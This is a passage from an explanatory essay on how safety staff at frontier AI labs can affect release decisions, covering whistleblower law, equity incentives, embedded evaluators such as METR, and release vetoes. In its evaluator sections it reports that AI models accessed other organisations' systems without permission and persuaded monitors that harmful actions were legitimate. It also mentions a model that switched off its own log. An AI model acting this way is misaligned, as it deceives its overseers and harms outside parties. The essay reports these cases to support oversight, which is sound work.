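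He concluded that people who can leave have less reason to stay and argue, but their managers have more reason to listen if they do. Ana's objections are therefore most powerful when executives believe she might leave and want her to stay. A commenter on *What if AI safety employees unionised* called resigning "a nuclear bomb sort of strategy", because it uses up an employee's bargaining power.

An AI company with plenty of money and applicants may hardly notice when the staff most worried about safety leave, just as the managers of the Nigerian railways hardly noticed when customers left. This is a good reason for Ana to stay if she is one of the last worried people on her team.

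But the same reasoning can keep her there too long. Hirschman noticed that people find it especially hard to leave an institution whose failures will harm them even after they have gone. Ana's company would still endanger her with its models after she quit, so the worse it becomes, the more she may feel she has to stay to prevent something worse. Hirschman also discussed American officials who opposed the Vietnam War but did not resign. Their colleagues came to treat them as the official dissenters, whose objections were predictable and therefore easy to discount. If Ana objects to every release and never leaves, she may end up in the same role.

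Ana could still have influence after leaving. Two of 80,000 Hours' examples of people who left and went on to do influential work are Jade Leung, who once led OpenAI's governance work and is now chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the AI Futures Project after he left OpenAI. Most people who leave won't get such prominent positions, so Ana should compare the value of staying with what she could realistically do if she left.

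### How shares weaken the threat

Employees at frontier AI companies receive much of their pay as shares that vest, meaning they get the shares in instalments and lose the rest if they leave. Suppose Ana's company promises her shares worth $2 million, a quarter of them at the end of each year. If she leaves after one year, she gives up $1.5 million. If she leaves after three, she gives up only $500,000. Executives can calculate these amounts too, so her threat to leave becomes more believable as she has less to lose. But if the share price has tripled by the end of the third year, she again has $1.5 million to lose. The company can also promise her more shares each year, so that she always has some left to lose.

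Ana keeps the shares she already owns if she leaves, so unlike her unvested shares, they don't make resigning expensive. But they fall in value if she wins an argument that costs the company money, which gives her a reason not to threaten to resign. At the tripled price, her first three instalments are worth $4.5 million. If an eight-week delay would lower the share price by 2%, persuading the executive to wait would cost her $90,000.

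Readers of Carlsmith's announcement argued about whether safety staff should own shares at all. One thought that someone who helps judge whether a model is safe shouldn't lose a fortune by deciding that it isn't. An Anthropic employee replied that they hardly ever thought about their shares when arguing for something commercially costly. Another reader objected that people don't notice everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders had good reason to be sceptical, but thought that friends, status and the wish not to upset colleagues were far stronger sources of bias.

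Carlsmith decided to accept the shares for now, partly for the freedom and security they would give him and partly because he could give some of the money away. According to another employee in the discussion, Anthropic matches early employees' donations three to one, on up to half of their shares. Giving shares away reduces the donor's personal interest in the company's success, but a donor who hopes to fund a lot of safety research still wants the share price to rise. But owning shares may make an employee more persuasive inside the company, because she can tell colleagues that she would lose money too.

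Ana can make her threat to leave more believable by living on much less than she earns, which is common advice to people in her position. Savings won't help as much if her visa depends on her job. *What if AI safety employees unionised* suggests that American non-profits could hire workers on such visas, since non-profits are exempt from the annual cap on skilled-worker visas, but warns that they would have to provide real work for everyone who left at once.

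### Writing a red line in advance

A personal red line is an event that an employee decides in advance would make them leave. The same post describes a typical failure, in which a researcher writes that she will quit if her company starts racing towards AGI, and tells her new boss, who nods seriously. Months later, the company drops its safety commitments. She doubts that leaving would change anything, so she resolves to go the next time the company crosses the line, and her boss now has less reason to believe her.

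Jeff Dean's 2018 pledge on autonomous weapons, which Demis Hassabis also signed, failed in a similar way. The signatories apparently did not say what they would do if Google acted against it. After Google signed its Pentagon contract, Alex Turner wrote in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that the signatories should "explain, renounce the pledge, or quit". When Dean left in August, he spoke of having more freedom to pursue scientific discoveries, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026). If he also objected to the contract, he never publicly warned Google that he might leave over it.

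A useful red line therefore states an event that other people can check, what the employee will do if it happens, and by when. If Ana writes "I will leave if the company becomes reckless", she can keep changing what she means by reckless. She would have less room to reinterpret "I will resign within 30 days if we release a model that the testing team advised against in writing", but her manager could avoid triggering it by asking the team to give its advice in person. She could also write down an earlier warning sign that would make her reconsider staying, such as managers discouraging written advice.

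In an interview that a commenter quoted under Carlsmith's post, Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, said that if he ran an AI company, he would want to stop once a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. In less clear cases, his decision would depend on whether stopping would persuade governments and rivals to act or only make them laugh. He didn't think he could name a test result in advance that would settle the decision.

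That is a reasonable way to make the best decision on the day, and it applies to Ana too, since her company might cross her line when she could do more good by staying. But the more freedom she keeps to reconsider, the less executives have to fear from her threat, so she has to give up some of that freedom to influence them before they decide. Doing so is most useful for someone they would hate to lose. For a junior employee they could replace in a month, a red line is mainly a way to notice how much her own standards have changed.

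*When would you leave Anthropic?*, by Lovkush, describes a conversation at a party in 2026 in which a researcher at Anthropic heard a proposal that staff should publish their red lines. The researcher predicted that people would copy out a meaningless statement to tick a box. Lovkush suggests that employees instead announce every six months that they have reconsidered the risks and decided to stay or leave. The two ended up discussing a private talk every six months, in which someone outside the company would help the researcher think through that decision. If Clara turns down the job, Ana could give her a copy of the red line and ask her to read it back twice a year.

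## Which arrangements make good intentions count?

Clara can remind Ana of her red line, but she can't make anyone at the company listen to Ana. Ana had an 80% chance of speaking up about a bad release, a 50% chance that her concern would then reach the executive, and a 40% chance that it would then change the decision, which gave her a 16% chance overall. Legal protection mainly makes her more likely to speak up. Outside evaluators may make her concern more likely to reach the executive, and a right to block the release would make it more likely to change the decision.

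### Protection for people who speak up

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars frontier AI companies from punishing certain employees for reporting a serious danger to the public or a violation of SB 53. Contracts can't override this. The employee can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or a manager or colleague with the power to investigate. If she shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. The largest companies must also run an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and tell their officers and directors about the reports every quarter. Ana could use this channel to bypass a manager who had cut her memo to one line.

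SB 53 protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Ana qualifies because she tests models, but an engineer who came across the same missing logs might not, and a contractor wouldn't. The danger must also come from a catastrophic risk, which means that a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The law doesn't protect employees who talk to journalists or outside evaluators, so it might not have helped Tomek Korbak, who says OpenAI dismissed him over how he communicated with an outside evaluator.

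The European Union's AI Act relies on a 2019 directive to protect whistleblowers, and the directive has covered breaches of the Act since August 2026. It protects contractors, job applicants and former staff as well as employees. It sometimes also protects people who go public, for example when the danger is imminent or the authorities have failed to act. But it covers only reports of breaches, so it doesn't protect someone who reports a danger that the Act permits. National courts in the EU enforce the directive, so it may be of little use to somebody who works in San Francisco.

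In May 2025, Senator Chuck Grassley and colleagues from both parties introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which would fill some of these gaps. It would protect employees and contractors nationwide who tell regulators, Congress or their own managers about a substantial and specific danger that a company has failed to deal with, even if the company has broken no law. Someone fired for reporting such a danger could win back their job with double back pay, and the company couldn't force the dispute into private arbitration. The bill has not passed, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it if Congress doesn't pass it before its term ends in early January 2027.

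Research on corporate fraud suggests that employees who report wrongdoing are worth protecting. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17% of them, compared with 10% for auditors and 7% for the Securities and Exchange Commission, the financial regulator. Of the employees whose names became public, 82% were fired, quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly.

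Paying whistleblowers seems to help. Under the False Claims Act, someone who exposes fraud against the US government can receive 15–30% of the money it recovers. Such cases are common in health care, where employees exposed 41% of the frauds in the study, compared with 14% in industries where these rewards were not available. Other differences between the industries could explain that gap, but later studies also found that rewards help. In 2021, Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos found that when court rulings made the rewards more attractive, employees filed more cases and a larger share of them ended in settlements, so the extra reports weren't mostly baseless. Philip Berger and Heemin Lee estimated in 2022 that the SEC's reward scheme had reduced accounting fraud by 12–22% at companies not previously exposed to such rewards.

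These rewards would do little for Ana. The SEC pays 10–30% of the penalties it collects, but only if they exceed $1 million, and the fine for a violation of SB 53 is at most $1 million. Even if California paid her 30% of that, she would get $300,000, and she would lose $1.5 million in shares by leaving after one year. Releasing a model too early may also be legal, unlike fraud. And even if the law guaranteed that Ana would speak up, her chance of stopping the release would rise only to 20%, about the same as if the company hired ten more people like her.

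### Outsiders with employee-like access

An attorney general's office may not know whether missing logs are a bug or a warning sign. An evaluator with technical expertise who works inside the company is more likely to know, and can ask Ana directly instead of waiting for her to risk speaking up.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which the non-profit, which evaluates frontier models, assessed AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to go further and admit embedded evaluators. Anthropic announced on 15 October that it had begun admitting them (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). Six METR employees got company equipment, workspace and roughly the access that Anthropic's own risk assessors have, according to EconoTimes (*Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*,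 2026). Progress at OpenAI is less clear, since on 8 October the three dismissed safety employees were still asking it to keep its promise.

Anthropic can't veto what the six publish, but it can require them to remove information in categories agreed in advance, and it decides what falls into those categories. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), a Japanese news report, adds that Anthropic generally withholds customer data, legally privileged material and the architecture of its models. Anthropic encourages staff to talk to the evaluators as they would to colleagues working on alignment risks. That would make Ana's conversation with an evaluator part of her job, a kind of protection SB 53 doesn't give her.

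A METR review published on 20 October gives some idea of what outsiders can find. Anthropic had concluded in its August risk report that, as of 15 July, its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that nobody intended. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the internal version of that report. METR did not yet have employee-like access. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but did neither.

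Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. 春夏冬 reports that the internal version contained unpublished examples of worrying behaviour and of how Anthropic's monitoring had responded. These examples led the reviewers to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, and that there was a higher risk of models sabotaging safety research. They asked Anthropic to publish four of the withheld items. Someone who read only the public version would have correctly concluded that the risk was low, but would have trusted the safeguards too much.

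The reviewers also found a gap in Anthropic's reasoning, because the company had tested whether its models could hide harmful actions but not whether they could use other tactics, such as persuading a monitor that a harmful action was legitimate. Models had since done this in real incidents. In an earlier review, METR (2026) had also agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. It noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer to a staff survey as a "no".

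Preparing records for outsiders can reveal problems that a company's own search missed. In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 test transcripts and disclosed three cases in which its models had got into other organisations' systems without permission. In August, while collecting transcripts for METR, it found a batch that its search had missed, which led it to a fourth case, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as serious. Apparently nobody at Anthropic had wanted to hide the fourth case, but the company did not find it until it had to show its records to somebody else.

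Deeper access can also give evaluators more information that they can't share. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to keep it from helping other AI developers. METR could still give its main conclusions and describe what was missing. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little catastrophic risk but thought they might plausibly have crossed an early warning threshold that Anthropic had set. The public has to take much of this on trust, but it now relies on METR as well as Anthropic.

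Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks that talk of "auditing" is premature because there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to escape human control. Accountants can check a company's books against shared rules, but METR has to use its own judgement. Cotra argues that proper standards can't develop while the evidence behind such judgements stays private.

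### Who watches the evaluators?

Amodei compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, some of whom work inside the largest banks. Beverly Hirtle, Anna Kovner and Matthew Plosser found evidence in 2020 that bank supervision works. In their study, American banks that got more attention from supervisors held safer loans than similar banks, without growing more slowly or earning less.

But supervisors can come to see things as the bank does, which economists call capture. After the financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor, what its supervisors had done wrong. His 2009 report described staff who deferred to the banks and were afraid to contradict their own bosses. One staff member thought capture set in within three weeks of starting the job. So the New York Fed had people like Ana too, and didn't listen to them either. Having many examiners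 doesn't guarantee success. Another American regulator had about 65 inside JPMorgan in 2012, when a group of the bank's London traders lost at least $6.2 billion.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that METR is too small and too close to the company to be a meaningful check. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic's definition of independence rules out owning its shares or depending on it financially or operationally, but doesn't mention friendship. Gyges made this argument a month before Anthropic published its terms, and METR's reviews have been harsher than the argument would predict. But METR's findings so far have not required Anthropic to stop anything, which is when capture would matter most.

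Who pays an auditor also matters. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported levels just under the legal limit. In an experiment published in 2013, Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of their measurements. Auditors under this system were 80% less likely to pass a factory that was over the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

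The White House accord lets each AI company find its own auditor, much as Gujarat did before the experiment. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture directly for similar work, although it says a pooled fund or the government should eventually pay evaluators. It has set itself a deadline of 15 December to propose how governments could support embedded evaluators. Assigning auditors at random would be harder in AI because few groups have the expertise, but a central fund to pay them would be easier to set up.

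An outsider could also do the narrower job of checking whether a company follows its own safety policy. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, cite research from other fields in which employees did better work when they expected an audit, and sometimes told auditors about problems they hadn't reported to senior managers. They also warn that employees may censor themselves with a reviewer, and that a poor review can create a false sense of security.

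Such a review checks whether a company follows its policy, not whether the policy is good. If Anthropic had released a model in January 2026 that its policy required it to hold back, a reviewer should have objected. After Anthropic changed the policy a month later, the same release might have passed. Homewood and colleagues suggest that companies could delay some actions until they comply in key areas, but in their minimal version of the review, a bad result wouldn't delay anything.

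If an evaluator raised the chance that Ana's concern reaches the executive from 50% to 90%, her chance of stopping the release would rise from 16% to about 29%. The executive could still release the model on Thursday after reading the evaluator's report.

### Who can stop a release?

The leading companies' published safety frameworks leave the final decision to executives or to people who answer to them. The table uses the 2025 frameworks except where later reporting describes a change.

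| Company | Who decides on a release | Can a safety official block it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman or someone he designates | No, its internal safety group only advises |
| Anthropic | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Perhaps, on paper |
| Google DeepMind | An unspecified "corporate governance body" | The framework names no such official |
| Meta | A leadership team | The framework names no such official |

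OpenAI has the clearest outside check, its foundation's safety committee. Anthropic's 2025 policy gave its Responsible Scaling Officer the strongest position of any safety official in the table, because the officer shared the decision with the chief executive. The policy didn't specify what would happen if they disagreed. The job had gone to co-founder Jared Kaplan, who would be hard for Amodei to push aside but owns about as many shares as Amodei and so has as much to lose from a delay. The February 2026 rewrite of the policy dropped the duty to pause, which left the officer with less to enforce.

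Companies increasingly use a model themselves before they sell it, so blocking a sale may come too late. Anthropic's August report covers a review that takes place before the company uses a model internally. But Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, complained that Anthropic's compliance framework, which is separate from its scaling policy, contains nothing binding about internal use. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei defended both documents as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is useful when nobody knows what the next model will be like, but it also leaves a safety official who objects with fewer rules to cite that the company has already accepted.

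So a safety official's refusal can be overruled at all four companies, except possibly Anthropic, and an official who keeps refusing can probably be replaced. Banks have tried to make this harder. Many have a chief risk officer, and since the financial crisis the Federal Reserve has required the largest banks to have that officer report to both the board's risk committee and the chief executive. In 2013, Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli measured how strong and independent risk officers were at large American banks, partly by comparing their pay with the chief executive's. Banks with stronger risk officers before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it and performed better. But cautious banks may have been more willing to appoint strong risk officers, so their caution may explain some of the difference.

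An AI company could give its safety officer similar protection by requiring its independent directors to consent to any dismissal or pay cut, and by publishing each case in which the chief executive overruled the officer. Suppose a veto of this kind raised the last of Ana's three numbers from 0.4 to 0.8. That alone would double her chance of stopping the release, from 16% to 32%. With protected reporting and an evaluator as well, her chance would be 1 × 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. The three arrangements together add 56 percentage points, while their separate gains total only 33, because a veto is of little use to an officer who never hears about the problem.

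### What careful organisations do

Even a strong veto depends on people noticing that something is wrong. Raymond Arnold, who helps run the online forum LessWrong, argued in 2023 that most plans for careful AI development overlook this organisational problem. Such plans usually involve building a model, studying it, using it to help make the next one safe, and stopping if it looks dangerous. The company must be able to stop at short notice and for a long time, on ambiguous evidence. Its researchers will find this frustrating, and some may leave for less careful rivals.

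Arnold thought that leaders had to put safety among their top three priorities, because companies tend to abandon anything lower. One reader replied that an organisation gets only one top priority, and that a company which put caution first would probably never get started. Anthropic's position at the frontier is some evidence against that reply, though the company would have to show that it can stop for longer than six weeks.

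Arnold drew on research into high-reliability organisations, which do dangerous work for years with very few serious accidents. In the 1980s, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, spent long periods with air traffic controllers, the crews of aircraft carriers and the staff of the Diablo Canyon nuclear power plant. Gene Rochlin, Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts reported in 1987 that even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier's flight deck who saw a danger had a duty to halt flights without asking a superior first. The navy did not punish sailors for false alarms, and often congratulated them publicly when they were right. When flying was at its busiest, decisions passed to whoever knew most about the problem, whatever their rank.

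For Ana, this would mean postponing the release herself and explaining afterwards. It would probably also make her more willing to report her own mistakes. At most companies, stopping a launch over a false alarm hurts a person's chances at the next promotion round.

The nuclear industry shows how outside pressure can support such habits. After the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, American nuclear companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants, because another accident anywhere could have ruined them all. In 1987, the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania had been sleeping on duty, and shut the plant down. The institute had been warning the plant's owner about its management for years, with little success until the commission closed the plant. During the shutdown, the institute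 sent the owner a scathing letter, and the company's chairman and president both left soon afterwards.

The researchers in these studies chose organisations that already had good safety records, so they couldn't tell whether less safe organisations had the same habits. In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), the political scientist Scott Sagan examined the American military's control of nuclear weapons, which also looked reliable from outside, and found a series of alarming near-accidents. Some of the conditions in these studies are also missing in AI. A carrier crew launches the same types of aircraft thousands of times and doesn't lose customers when it waits, whereas an AI company trains a new and poorly understood model every few months. The right to halt work without punishment would carry over most easily, because it doesn't require anyone to understand the technology fully.

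### Do rules still depend on good people?

Somebody still has to write these rules, staff the safety team and decide when to use a veto, so these arrangements may seem only to move the problem. Evidence from surgery partly supports this objection. In 2009, Atul Gawande, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that when eight hospitals around the world adopted a short safety checklist, deaths after surgery fell from 1.5% to 0.8%. Ontario then made its hospitals use such checklists. David Urbach and colleagues compared 101 of those hospitals before and after, and found that deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, which could have been chance. The hospitals reported almost perfect compliance. Ontario's death rate was already low, so there was less to gain, but some surgical teams probably also ticked the boxes without having the conversations that the checklist was meant to start.

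But a good rule reduces how many good people a company needs and how brave they have to be. Ana's company had no such rule, so it postponed the release only after 30 of her colleagues refused to work, each risking a bonus. If a release needs the testing team's signature, one person can stop it by declining to sign, which is part of that person's job. Managers who want an easy launch will then try to choose that person, but directors, evaluators and journalists can monitor one appointment much more easily than the courage of a hundred employees.

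The opposite worry is that procedures crowd out judgement. Arnold had heard that some people who work with dangerous microbes see their safety rules as excessive and designed to protect the institution from blame, so they learn to stop paying attention to them. Being watched can have a similar effect. Ethan Bernstein found in 2012 that workers in a Chinese phone factory hid useful shortcuts from their managers, and that output rose by 10–15% when a curtain gave them some privacy. AI researchers who expect an evaluator to read every message might voice their frankest doubts only in private conversations, where neither the evaluator nor the executive would hear them.

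This is a reason to have fewer and better rules, and to let the people who use them make changes. At Diablo Canyon, staff constantly revised the plant's written procedures. American naval aviators follow very detailed manuals, which carry a notice that they are no substitute for sound judgement. An AI company could likewise require every model to pass a short list of tests and let its testers halt a release for reasons not on the list. A list written before Ana's tests would probably not have mentioned a model that switched off its own log.
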